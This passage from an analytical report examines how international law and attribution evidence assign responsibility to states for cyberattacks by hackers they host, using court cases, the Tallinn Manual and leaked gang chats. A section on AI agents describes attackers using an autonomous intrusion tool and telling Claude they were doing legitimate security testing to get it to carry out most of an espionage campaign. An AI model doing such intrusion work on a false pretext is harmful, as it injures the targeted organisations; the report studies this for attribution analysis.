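Khomeini's praise alone would probably not have made the embassy occupation an act of the Iranian state. He also decided to prolong the occupation and use it as pressure, which he could do because the hostages were still there. A finished cyberattack can't be prolonged, so praise for it is a much weaker basis for attribution. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that "patriotic hackers" might in theory have interfered in American elections. Chatham House concludes that these remarks would be unlikely to meet the test on their own. A government at level 4 can therefore praise its hackers without their attacks being attributed to it.

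Shielding an ongoing attack may be different. According to Chen and colleagues, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential restatement of cyber law by a group of experts, suggests that a state might adopt a private operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from countermeasures. If so, a government could move from level 5 to full responsibility by defending the hackers' servers.

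### When a state answers for its own help

Article 16 covers only a state that knowingly helps *another state* to commit a wrongful act, for example by lending malware to its army for an unlawful attack. It therefore does not directly apply to a government that equips a private gang of hackers. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice used article 16 only as a guide when it considered complicity in genocide, and it found no conclusive proof that Belgrade had known of the genocidal plan when it supplied the aid.

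When a state helps a private group, lawyers therefore look for another rule that the help itself breaks. In the Nicaragua case, the court found several such breaches. The United States had used force unlawfully by arming and training the contras, even though the contras' own acts were not attributable to it. Giving them money was not a use of force, but it was unlawful intervention, because the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua over matters that a state may decide for itself. The court also condemned the United States for giving the contras a manual on psychological operations that advised acts contrary to humanitarian law, but it did not attribute any resulting crimes to the United States.

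This route works less well for ordinary cybercrime. In *Scenario 14* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online collection of worked legal problems, a ransomware gang disables hospitals and city offices in another country. The analysis concludes that this was probably not coercive intervention, even if a state was behind it, because the gang wanted a ransom and was not trying to change the victim government's policy. A host government that gave such a gang technical help for a share of the profits might therefore not break the rule against intervention that the United States was found to have broken in Nicaragua, though its conduct would hardly be less objectionable.

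### When a state answers for inaction

A court can find that a state failed to exercise due diligence without proof that its government helped the attackers. The classic case is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors and officers died. Britain argued that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The judges found that Britain had not proved this and that the origin of the mines remained "a matter for conjecture". They still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

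The Corfu Channel judgment is still the best guide to how a court might infer a state's knowledge. Albania's control of its territory did not by itself make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a victim can't easily collect evidence inside another state's borders, so the judges allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence. The strongest indirect evidence was physical. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. Naval experts who visited the site reported that a normal lookout with binoculars would have noticed the minelaying.

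The Albanian government's behaviour also suggested that it knew about the minelaying. It had been guarding its waters so closely that an Albanian battery fired towards two British cruisers in May. After the explosions, it objected to the British fleet's activities but not to the minelaying, and it opened no judicial investigation. By analogy, a government that closely monitors its country's internet traffic would struggle to claim that it had missed a large attack. Governments that monitor less could plead ignorance more credibly, which could discourage the vigilance that due diligence is hoped to encourage.

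Corfu also shows that a judgment can settle one level of responsibility and leave a higher one open. Albania knew and did nothing, which is level 3 on Healey's scale. Britain alleged collusion, which would have been level 6 or 7, but did not prove it.

The first phase of the Tehran case was a clearer example of the same failure. The Iranian authorities knew that they had to protect the embassy and had the means to do so, but they did nothing to prevent or stop the attack. The International Court of Justice contrasted this inaction with the appropriate steps they had taken in similar incidents at the time. Yemen's selective crackdowns, which Byman described, similarly suggest that the government could act when it chose to. In the embassy's case, treaties also expressly required the host government to protect it.

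Courts are less willing to presume that a state is responsible for what happens in remote territory. The International Court of Justice would not assume that Nicaragua's government was responsible for arms reaching rebels in El Salvador from Nicaraguan territory, because it thought a limited traffic might well continue without the government's knowledge. The court also noted that evidence of military aid after early 1981 was very weak, even though the United States had deployed extensive monitoring equipment in the region.

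The Congo's dispute with Uganda tested the difference between inability and toleration more directly. Uganda, whose troops had entered eastern Congo, argued among other things that the Congolese government had tolerated rebels who raided Uganda from there. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2005. The rebels worked in remote mountains where the central government had almost no presence, and the judges would not equate its inaction with toleration. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) reports that Uganda itself said President Kabila had invited its troops in because the Congolese army lacked the resources to control the eastern provinces, which did not help Uganda's argument.

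Together, these cases distinguish Healey's level 2 from level 3 quite well. The courts examine what the government knew and what it could have done, and they don't treat its silence as an admission that it knew or could have acted.

In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice added influence to the test. It held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, although the genocide was not Serbia's own act. The massacre took place outside Serbia, but Serbia had political, military and financial ties to the killers, knew of the serious risk, and did nothing to restrain them. It had a duty to try with whatever means it had, even if success was uncertain. Bosnia received no compensation for the killings because the court could not conclude that an attempt by Serbia would have prevented them.

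In July 2025 the International Court of Justice strengthened this line of argument in an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion confirmed that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The standard depends partly on each state's capabilities. The opinion is not binding, and a government can reply that a rule about the climate doesn't settle its duties on hacking. Even so, a government at level 2 because it has never passed a law against hacking might now have to explain why it hasn't.

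### How much proof

A claimant must prove its case, and the more serious the charge, the stronger the evidence must be. Chen and colleagues describe four common standards, from lowest to highest. *Prima facie* evidence is enough to support a claim until someone rebuts it. A preponderance of evidence outweighs the evidence on the other side. Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no rational doubt. The International Court of Justice does not formally use these standards, but in the Bosnian case it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, which Chen and colleagues think is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

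In the Congo case, the International Court of Justice said it is cautious about evidence that a party prepared for the trial or that comes from a single source. It prefers accounts from the time by people with direct knowledge, and it gives particular attention to reliable evidence in which officials admit facts that harm their own state. For cyberattacks, this would favour an intelligence officer's leaked message over a victim government's press release. Even though the war had thousands of witnesses, the court did not find it proved that Ugandan troops had joined an attack on the Kitona airbase.

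Because courts demand more proof for graver charges, their judgments are good evidence of a state's minimum level of responsibility but poor evidence of its maximum. A finding that a state failed to prevent an attack does not rule out that it did something worse. Serbia and Albania were each at level 3 *at least*, and the court declined to go higher because the evidence was insufficient.

Some writers have proposed making the host state prove its innocence in cyber cases, since it can examine the machines and the victim cannot. Chen and colleagues conclude that current law does not allow this. Outside court, where nearly all such disputes stay, the standard of proof is contested. The Chinese lawyers in the group think that a state needs evidence above some threshold before it takes countermeasures. Their European colleagues reply that the law sets no specific standard, and that a state which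 acts on a mistaken attribution risks committing a wrong itself. The prevailing view is that governments should demand more certainty for a more severe response, which is sensible but leaves each government to judge its own evidence.

The two teams also disagree about evidence that spies obtain by breaking into the host state's networks. The Chinese lawyers would in principle reject it as a basis for public attribution. The Europeans would let a state use it but hold that state separately responsible for the intrusion. The judges in the Corfu Channel case came closer to the European position. After the explosions, Britain swept the channel without Albania's consent and recovered 22 mines. The judges ruled that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, but they still relied on the mines as evidence.

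### Cyber rules and the states that accept them

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies this law to cyberspace. Its rules on attribution largely follow the International Law Commission's articles, and rule 17 covers private hackers. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (Jensen and Watts, 2017) sets out the manual's two rules on inaction. Under rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence to prevent the use of its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such operations. The manual's experts thought a state could breach the duty if it should have known of the attack, but they did not require it to monitor its networks.

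The International cyber law: interactive toolkit breaks the duty into six conditions, all of which a victim must establish:

1. Someone acts against the victim state's rights.
2. The operation comes from or passes through the host state's territory, or infrastructure under its control.
3. The act would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out.
4. It has serious adverse consequences for the victim.
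5. The host state knows about it, or should.
6. The host state could act, but doesn't take all feasible measures.

In the toolkit's ransomware scenario, the host government praises the hackers and does not extradite them, yet the analysis finds no breach because the malware was so complex and new that the government could not reasonably have known about it. This result depends on the order of events, since the attacks stopped after several weeks and the victim identified the hackers only afterwards. If the victim had called in the first week with names and server addresses, and the host government had refused to act while the hospitals were still offline, the fifth condition would have been easy to meet. The telephone call Healey imagines could therefore help establish a legal breach as well as serve a political purpose.

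Chatham House reports that most states that have published a position on due diligence in cyberspace regard it as binding, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not consider it customary law. If the United States asked Russia to stop a private gang and Russia refused, Russia would, on the US view, be ignoring the UN norm on the use of territory but not breaking a binding rule. France could make the same request and treat a refusal as a breach.

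Governments have been even less willing to make formal legal accusations. Chatham House finds that they have often publicly blamed others for cyberattacks, but that no state has explicitly connected such an accusation to a violation of international law. This is partly because the law is unsettled. Some governments also fear retaliation or lack evidence they could confidently defend, and others prefer ambiguous rules because they run cyber operations of their own. A government that declines to call an attack unlawful may therefore be protecting its own freedom to do something similar, so its silence is not evidence that the host state had a low level of responsibility.

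A state generally has to accept an international court's jurisdiction before another state can sue it there, and states accused of cyberattacks are unlikely to do so. Chatham House knows of no international court case about cyber operations so far. Lawyers therefore rely on analogies to cases about mines, embassies or wars when they assess how responsible a state is for hackers it hosts.

### Retorsion, countermeasures and necessity

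Retorsion requires no legal finding because it consists of unfriendly acts that are already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or cutting voluntary aid. A government may therefore use it against a host state at any level of responsibility, even one that has done nothing wrong. The limits on its use are political. For example, a government could lawfully expel the diplomats of a country whose police are helping it, but doing so would be a serious mistake.

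A victim state may take countermeasures only if the host state has breached its obligations. It must first demand that the host state meet them. It must normally also give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights without doing either. Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, want more latitude on notice in cyber cases, because a warning could ruin the measure or expose a secret capability. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make the host state comply, not to punish it. Chatham House gives the example of breaking into the host state's infrastructure to disable the servers behind an attack.

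Jensen and Watts add that only the injured state may take countermeasures. On that view, Estonia's allies could have expelled Russian diplomats on its behalf in 2007, but could not have broken a treaty with Russia. Estonia has since argued that friendly states should be able to take countermeasures too, but this remains disputed.

A state in extreme danger can also plead necessity. It may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, provided that it doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. It doesn't have to attribute the attack to anyone, so the plea can help a victim that knows which server is shutting down its hospitals but not whose server it is. In most cases, though, the conditions are too demanding for necessity to replace establishing responsibility.

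The UN Security Council can also act against a threat to peace, including by condemning a state that lets attackers use its territory. It has never adopted a resolution specifically about malicious cyber operations. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that described North Korean hacking in detail.

### Force on a host state's soil

A state may use force without the Security Council's permission only in self-defence against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that a state can commit an armed attack by sending irregular fighters across a border, if the scale and effects match an attack by regular troops. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not enough. A government that arms a group can therefore break the ban on force without giving the victim a right to respond with force.

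The case is harder when a private group launches an armed attack from a country whose government did not send it. The United States and some other governments argue that the victim may use force against the group there if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on this argument when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Its supporters point out that the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and does not require the attacker to be a state. They also cite the Security Council resolutions that reaffirmed the right of self-defence after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. It also seems hard to tell a country under attack that it must wait because the neighbouring government has no effective army.

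Opponents hold that the attack must be attributable to the host state before anyone may use force on its territory without consent. In the Congo case, the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence partly because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo, though it left open whether large-scale attacks by irregulars might ever justify force. The court's earlier Corfu judgment also weighs against such force. Britain had defended its minesweeping as self-help, but the court answered that respect for territorial sovereignty is an essential foundation of international relations and treated Albania's failures only as extenuating circumstances.

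The objection most relevant to Healey's scale is that the word "unable" can expose a government to force even when it has broken no duty. The victim may not take even peaceful countermeasures against a level 2 government that does everything it can, but under the doctrine that government may have to accept air strikes on its territory. Supporters can answer that the force is aimed at the group and not at the government, but people who live near the target are still at risk. The state that wants to strike also decides for itself whether the host is unable, so a powerful government would have a strong incentive to reach that conclusion before it had seriously offered help.

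The case is somewhat stronger against an unwilling government at level 3, because it has chosen to let the attacks continue. Neither version applies to most cybercrime, because the attack must still be comparable to an armed one. The toolkit describes it as doubtful that ransomware which led to preventable injuries in hospitals was even a use of force.

### The danger of relying on due diligence

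If due diligence is binding, a victim state that cannot prove who is behind an operation may still have a lawful response. Jensen and Watts imagine that State B incites violence in State A through computers in State C. State A cannot prove State B's involvement, so it cannot take countermeasures against State B. But it can tell State C what is happening. If State C then knowingly leaves the computers running, State C has committed a wrong of its own, and State A may take countermeasures against it.

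Jensen and Watts warn that this remedy may do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. They fear that officials who get used to taking countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, will take their other obligations less seriously. They expect more states to breach the duty, especially if it grows to include monitoring that poorer countries cannot afford, and they expect exchanges of countermeasures to follow. Powerful states that can enforce their own rights may also lose interest in building common institutions. The actual attacker, meanwhile, escapes and can move to computers in another careless country.

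The first of these dangers is the most speculative. Jensen and Watts themselves say that the effect of countermeasures on respect for law needs more research, and it would be difficult to measure because governments so rarely call their responses countermeasures. Their point about poorer countries is more serious, but it applies mainly to a wider duty than the one in the *Tallinn Manual*. If a state only has to take feasible steps against attacks it knows about, a government at level 2 is not in breach.

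The concern about targeting the wrong state also depends on the level of responsibility. If State C knew about the attack and could have stopped it quickly, the countermeasures respond to its own choice not to act, and it can end them by acting. But if State A has misjudged what State C knew or could do, it is punishing a bystander and has itself broken the law. Confusing level 2 with level 3 is therefore the most serious mistake.

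### The ten levels in law

The table below assumes an operation that causes serious harm and would be unlawful if the host state carried it out. The victim may use retorsion at every level and, in rare cases, invoke necessity, so the last column lists only its other options. Self-defence always requires an armed attack. The main legal boundary falls around level 6, higher than Interface's threshold for "state-backed" operations. Above that boundary, the law treats an operation ordered by a general much the same as one carried out by a unit disobeying orders.

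| Level | Likely legal status | Further responses open to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Not the state's act, and no breach while it takes feasible steps | None against a cooperating state |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Not the state's act. **Disputed:** whether failing to create basic laws or police powers is a breach | **Disputed:** force against the attackers if the state is "unable" |
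| 3. State-ignored | Not the state's act. **Disputed:** breach of due diligence if it knew, or should have known, and could have acted | **Disputed:** countermeasures for that breach; force against the attackers if the state is "unwilling" |
| 4. State-encouraged | As at level 3, since praise is not adoption. In war, encouraging breaches of humanitarian law is itself unlawful | **Disputed:** as at level 3 |
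| 5. State-shaped | Usually not the state's act, but the help may be unlawful intervention if it aims to coerce the victim state | Countermeasures if the help is unlawful. **Disputed:** otherwise as at level 3 |
| 6. State-coordinated | **Disputed:** the state's act if its "suggestions" amount to instructions, or if overall control is enough. Otherwise as at level 5 | Countermeasures and self-defence if it is the state's act. Otherwise as at level 5 |
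| 7. State-ordered | The state's act under article 8 | Countermeasures; self-defence |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | The state's act under articles 4 and 7, if the attackers acted in an official capacity | Countermeasures; self-defence |
| 9. State-executed | The state's act under article 4 | Countermeasures; self-defence |
| 10. State-integrated | The state's act: article 4 for its own forces, and article 8 for outsiders under its command | Countermeasures; self-defence |

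## Technical traces and leaked records

No international court has yet judged a cyberattack, so governments that want to assess how responsible a host state is for one have to use other evidence. Most of it is traces that hackers leave on computers, but occasionally somebody publishes a hacking group's internal messages or files. Traces are good evidence of who carried out an attack but poor evidence of what a government wanted or ordered. Leaked records can show both, though they often depend on the word of criminals.

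### From a server to a government

An investigation usually starts with a small sign of intrusion, such as a strange program on an office computer. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the work that follows into three stages, in which investigators ask how the attackers got in, then what kind of operation it was, and finally who was responsible and why. Investigators tend to become less certain at each stage, because a log file may be enough to establish how somebody broke in but rarely shows why.

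Servers often provide the first link between one attack and another. Hackers need servers to send commands to the computers they have infected, and they tend to reuse these servers because setting up new ones takes time and money. Shared software can also link attacks if few people have it, but a program that anyone can download is much weaker evidence. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two programs shared important code that was not widely available.

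Working hours can suggest where hackers live. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers had switched off parts of their control system at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. Language can also be a clue, as with the malware Careto, which contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warn that both kinds of clue are easy to fake, so investigators mostly use them to support a theory they already have.

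The choice of target gives some idea of the motive. In an operation that researchers exposed in 2014, a program searched infected computers for the words "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Thieves would want credit card numbers, so the program probably served an intelligence agency.

By this point analysts may have identified a group, but only by a nickname. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide for members of the US Congress, says security companies have generally stopped there and avoided naming a state. To go further, analysts need to find a person or a building. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike found both by tracing a hacker's alias, "cpyy". Registration records connected it to a man named Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Military hats and buildings in the pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai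 headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army.

Rid and Buchanan think governments are better at attribution than even the most capable companies because governments can also use secret sources. In 1998 American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at US defence and research agencies. Investigators even checked old overhead images of particular buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They needed such sources to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

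### How investigators state their confidence

American investigators use three degrees of confidence, according to the Congressional Research Service. High confidence means they believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party is responsible and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means they find the evidence clear and convincing but accept that other explanations are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps.

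These phrases resemble the standards of proof in court, but investigators can use them without meeting a court's standard. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* makes this point and adds that American intelligence rules keep confidence separate from probability. "Very likely" describes how probable a claim is, while "moderate confidence" describes how well supported that estimate is. Analysts must not put both in one sentence, because readers would confuse them.

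Investigators need to be precise about the relationship between a group and a state, however confident they are. Britain's National Crime Agency reported an official assessment that a hacking group called Star Blizzard was "almost certainly subordinate" to Centre 18, a unit of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service. This wording covers both the certainty and the relationship, and it puts the host state at level 7 or above. "State-sponsored, with high confidence" would have expressed about the same certainty but left open everything from level 5 to level 10.

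Interface, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the states it studied only occasionally mentioned technical evidence when they publicly blamed another state for an attack, and seldom said how confident they were.

The Congressional Research Service also ranks accusations by authority. A conviction comes first, followed by an indictment, an official statement, a security company's research, press reports based on unnamed officials, and finally a victim's unsupported claim. This order is sensible for deciding who carried out an attack, but less helpful for deciding the level of state responsibility, since a court can convict a hacker without finding out who asked for the hack.

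### Ignoring and encouraging look the same

Suppose the government of Arden, the invented country with a ransomware gang, ignores the gang on Monday (level 3), and a minister praises the hackers on television on Tuesday (level 4). The gang still uses the same malware and servers, keeps the same hours and avoids victims in Arden. An analyst could establish level 4 by watching the broadcast, but not by examining the computers of the hospitals under attack. If an official telephoned the gang on Wednesday to suggest a target (level 6), the only trace might be a slightly odd choice of victim.

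Traces are more useful when the attackers work for the state. In July 2025 Britain and NATO accused the GRU of using malware called Authentic Antics against Microsoft Outlook email accounts. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the British government said the hackers belonged to the GRU's 85th Main Special Service Centre. If that is correct, the attacks fit level 9, although level 8 remains possible, as it does for the GRU officers Estonia identified.

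Technical help from a state can also leave a trace. Analysts have some reason to suspect level 5 or above if a gang uses a program that they have previously seen only a state unit use. Rid and Buchanan mention research on "digital quartermasters", suppliers that give the same software to several affiliated groups. But the gang might have bought or stolen the program, so analysts would still need to know how the gang got it.

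State hackers can also disguise themselves as criminals. Recorded Future's *Ransomware as a State-Sponsored Weapon* describes a China-linked group that allegedly used ransomware in 2022 to conceal espionage, and Iranian operators who attached ransom notes to attacks designed to destroy data. In 2020, ransomware called ColdLock hit Taiwan's energy and semiconductor industries. Some reports said the attackers demanded no money, while others mentioned a demand for $3,000, which is too little to be a likely motive for attacking an energy company. An analyst who took such ransom notes at face value could wrongly put a government at level 3 instead of level 9.

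Suspicion can also lead analysts to blame a state without proof. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators tracing an attack on the national oil company to a few local Shia activists. The investigators might assume that Iran gave the orders, even though nothing they had found showed it. Hackers add to the confusion by claiming attacks they did not carry out.

According to Chatham House, companies such as Google and Microsoft deal with this uncertainty by looking for signs of alignment with a state, such as the choice and timing of targets, shared tools and political statements. They avoid claiming that the state controls a group unless the evidence is overwhelming. This caution is justified, but alignment alone doesn't show which level applies, because a group can be aligned with its government at any level from 3 to 7.

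### AI agents and the signs of a state

Analysts have long treated great skill or scale as a sign that a state was involved. Stuxnet is the classic example. It exploited four or five previously unknown software flaws, and its makers needed detailed information about the equipment in one Iranian plant. They also had to test it, presumably on the same type of centrifuge. Rid and Buchanan concluded that no non-state group, and few governments, could have done this.

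AI has weakened this inference for more ordinary break-ins. Artex, a free program that appeared in the summer of 2026, lets a language model break into networks once a user describes a goal in plain words. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that it allows people with little technical expertise to run complex operations against several targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after they began targeting the victim. In one campaign, thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. A few years earlier, an analyst who saw one group attack so many organisations so quickly might have suspected a well-staffed agency.

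*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use Artex, so finding it on a network does not show who used it. Its origin is also weak evidence of who used it. The developer is reportedly a Chinese engineer, and the FBI notes that Chinese models are the most common in the copies that attackers run. But the most popular of those models were capable, cheap and short on safeguards, which would appeal to a thief in any country. In December 2026, the FBI published 102 internet addresses along with technical fingerprints of the program, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The fingerprints should help defenders recognise Artex, but they identify a tool that thousands of people could have downloaded.

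*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a 24 November finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks using such agents had risen markedly since September. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers without them. But the NCSC stressed that they exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no capabilities beyond those a typical attacker could already get.

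If the NCSC is right, the number and speed of attacks are now poor evidence that a state was involved, but secret knowledge and rare equipment are still fairly good evidence. An AI agent can test thousands of networks for a forgotten password, but its owner would still need a centrifuge to rehearse an attack like Stuxnet. Stealth may also remain evidence of a state for a while, since the NCSC found that current agents are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might not be.

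Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also suggests that an attacker's skill has become less informative. The company studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI tools, not in their technical skill. AI probably weakens some of the smaller clues too. An agent can work through lunchtime in Shanghai, and a language model can write a fraudulent email without a non-native speaker's mistakes.

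Users' requests to AI models are also a new source of evidence for investigators, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can examine them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of important decisions. It concluded with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

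This case shows why AI makes an operation's scale harder to interpret. A state-backed group used the model to save labour, and a criminal group could do the same. Anthropic's records must have shown in detail what the hackers wanted from Claude, but the published report named no Chinese agency and gave outsiders little evidence for checking the link to the state. On the public evidence, China's responsibility could be anywhere from level 5 to level 10. Even complete records of what the hackers told Claude would not show what an official had told the hackers. If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no records.

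Investigators can still recognise states. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the head of the NCSC traced most of Britain's nationally significant incidents to hostile governments. But the NCSC has access to secret intelligence, and AI will probably be a bigger problem for outsiders who rely on traces alone.

### The Conti and Trickbot chats

Leaked messages sometimes record conversations about the state that would leave no trace on a victim's computer. Some members of Trickbot, a gang named after its malware, developed the Conti ransomware. In February 2022, days after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, somebody began publishing Conti's internal chats, and Trickbot's were leaked soon afterward.

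Recorded Future's analysts found that four senior members openly discussed their relationships with Russian intelligence. One of them, who called himself "Professor", provided a list for the GRU to review. Some researchers think it was a list of past victims that the GRU could then attack itself. If so, it shows that the gang helped the state, but not that the state chose the gang's targets. If GRU officers had instead marked the names that interested them and sent the list back, Russia would be at level 6 for the attacks that followed.

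Another passage in the chat log leaves unclear who was paying whom. Professor knew that his "paying" contacts in the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, wanted information related to COVID-19. Recorded Future infers that he was either an informant or bribing SVR officers to avoid arrest. If the SVR was buying information, Russia could be at level 6 or 7 for any hacking Professor did to get it. The chat log would look much the same if a bribed officer was asking for a favour, but Russia might then be no higher than level 3.

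Conti members supposedly targeted people at Bellingcat, a network of investigators who work from public sources, for the FSB. In July 2020, Conti broke into Academi, the American private military company formerly called Blackwater, and the Russian government seems to have received some of the files. Recorded Future could not determine whether anyone had ordered the Academi attack or whether the hackers had acted out of patriotism.

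The chats therefore support different levels for different operations. For Conti's ordinary ransomware attacks, they suggest level 3, because talk of protection and official contacts does not show that anyone helped with those attacks. If the hackers were working for the FSB, Russia was at level 6 or 7 for the Bellingcat operation, but a member could have exaggerated the official role in a level 3 operation. The range for Academi is also 3 to 7, but the case for the higher levels is weaker, because a government can receive stolen files without having asked for them. If officials had made it known that they welcomed such gifts, level 4 would be about right.

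The gang's members had good reason to exaggerate their ties to the FSB, since colleagues would be less likely to cheat someone with friends there. Recorded Future lists "direct, tasking-level coordination" among its key findings from leaked communications, but in its detailed account of the Conti and Trickbot chats, it calls the evidence of tasking "anecdotal" and the officials "unknown". The more cautious description fits the examples better.

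European governments have since linked the gang to Russian intelligence more publicly, but this adds little evidence about the level of state responsibility. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that the European Union sanctioned Trickbot and Conti developers together with a senior GRU officer, though people can appear on the same sanctions list without having worked together.

### The Black Basta chats

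Black Basta was a later ransomware gang that included people from Conti's circle. Its chats became public in February 2025. In them, a developer known as "Chuck" claimed that "Bentley", the leader of Trickbot, had links to the FSB. Recorded Future identifies Bentley as Vitalii Kovalev, whom German authorities have named as Conti's leader.

This claim is weaker than the Conti material, because Chuck was talking about somebody else's contacts. The alias is also ambiguous, since Recorded Future's list of wanted Trickbot members gives the name "Bentley" to both Kovalev and another man, Maksim Galochkin. Chuck's description of Bentley as the leader fits Kovalev better. In 2024, before the Black Basta chats came out, the National Crime Agency had written that Kovalev had a relationship with Russian intelligence. The statement gave no details, so it supports the claim that he had contacts but does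 not show what they did for him.

In September 2024 a Conti member told Black Basta's "Tramp" about being released from custody. Recorded Future regards such brief, unpublicised detentions as a sign that the state is protecting the gang, but police also release suspects when they lack a case. The chats are most consistent with level 3. Level 4 or 5 is possible if the alleged FSB link brought encouragement or practical help. A higher level is not justified, because neither exchange connects an official to a particular attack.

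### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 an unknown person posted to the code-sharing website GitHub several hundred files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that sold hacking services to the Chinese government. The files included contracts, sales material and chats in which employees complained about their pay. In March 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police.

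These records reveal more about the state's role than the Russian chats do because they identify customers. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sold to at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The company charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

The prosecutors described two ways i-Soon did business, which belong at different levels. Sometimes a bureau asked i-Soon to hack a particular target. This is level 7, because a state agency hired a company to carry out the attack. At other times i-Soon chose the victim, stole the data and then looked for a bureau to buy it. No official ordered these thefts, but a government that regularly buys stolen data encourages and funds more of them, so level 4 or 5 fits best. The distinction would also matter in court, where only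 the commissioned attacks would clearly count as China's own acts under article 8.

Level 10 seems unlikely for either kind of work. Buying from the same supplier does not put dozens of bureaus under a common command, and the company had to look for buyers, so it was not simply following orders. It would also be hard to blame the trade on a few corrupt officers when so many official bureaus were customers.

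The sales material may exaggerate what i-Soon could do, since it was meant to win contracts. The employees' complaints about wages are more credible because they would not have helped the company sell anything. The indictment supports the leaked files but is not completely independent of them, since prosecutors could have read the leak. Its allegations have also not been tested at trial.

### Britain's account of Evil Corp

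Evil Corp, a Moscow crime group built around the family of its leader, Maksim Yakubets, extorted at least $300 million from victims around the world. In an unusually direct claim, the National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) states that before 2019 Russian intelligence services tasked the group with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies.

If this is accurate, Russia was at level 7 for those operations, or at level 6 if "tasked" covers looser suggestions. But the agency names no operation, target or officer, and it describes its sources only in general terms, as police intelligence, an NCSC assessment, private industry reports and public material. It also says Yakubets was "developing or seeking to develop" relationships with FSB, SVR and GRU officials, which also covers failed attempts. A government with access to the underlying intelligence may have good grounds for level 7, but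 an outsider has to trust the agency, and a court applying the effective control test would have no specific operation to examine.

In 2017 US prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing criminal hackers who broke into 500 million Yahoo accounts. The indictment was a more complete accusation because it identified the officers, the hackers and the target. It supports level 7, where the government directs the proxy. But if the officers had hidden the operation from their superiors, the case would not quite fit level 7 or level 8, where the state's own forces do the hacking.

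Evil Corp's ordinary extortion should be graded separately, and the public evidence supports level 3. In December 2019, the United States charged Yakubets and imposed sanctions on the group. According to the National Crime Agency, his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official, then provided senior members with security and made sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

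Benderskiy's exact position therefore matters. The Record reports that he does not appear to hold any formal post in the security services. He may have been carrying out state policy or using old friendships to help his son-in-law. The Russian government could hardly claim ignorance after the American charges, so level 3 is the minimum. If serving officials supplied the security or otherwise helped the group continue its attacks, level 5 would be appropriate.

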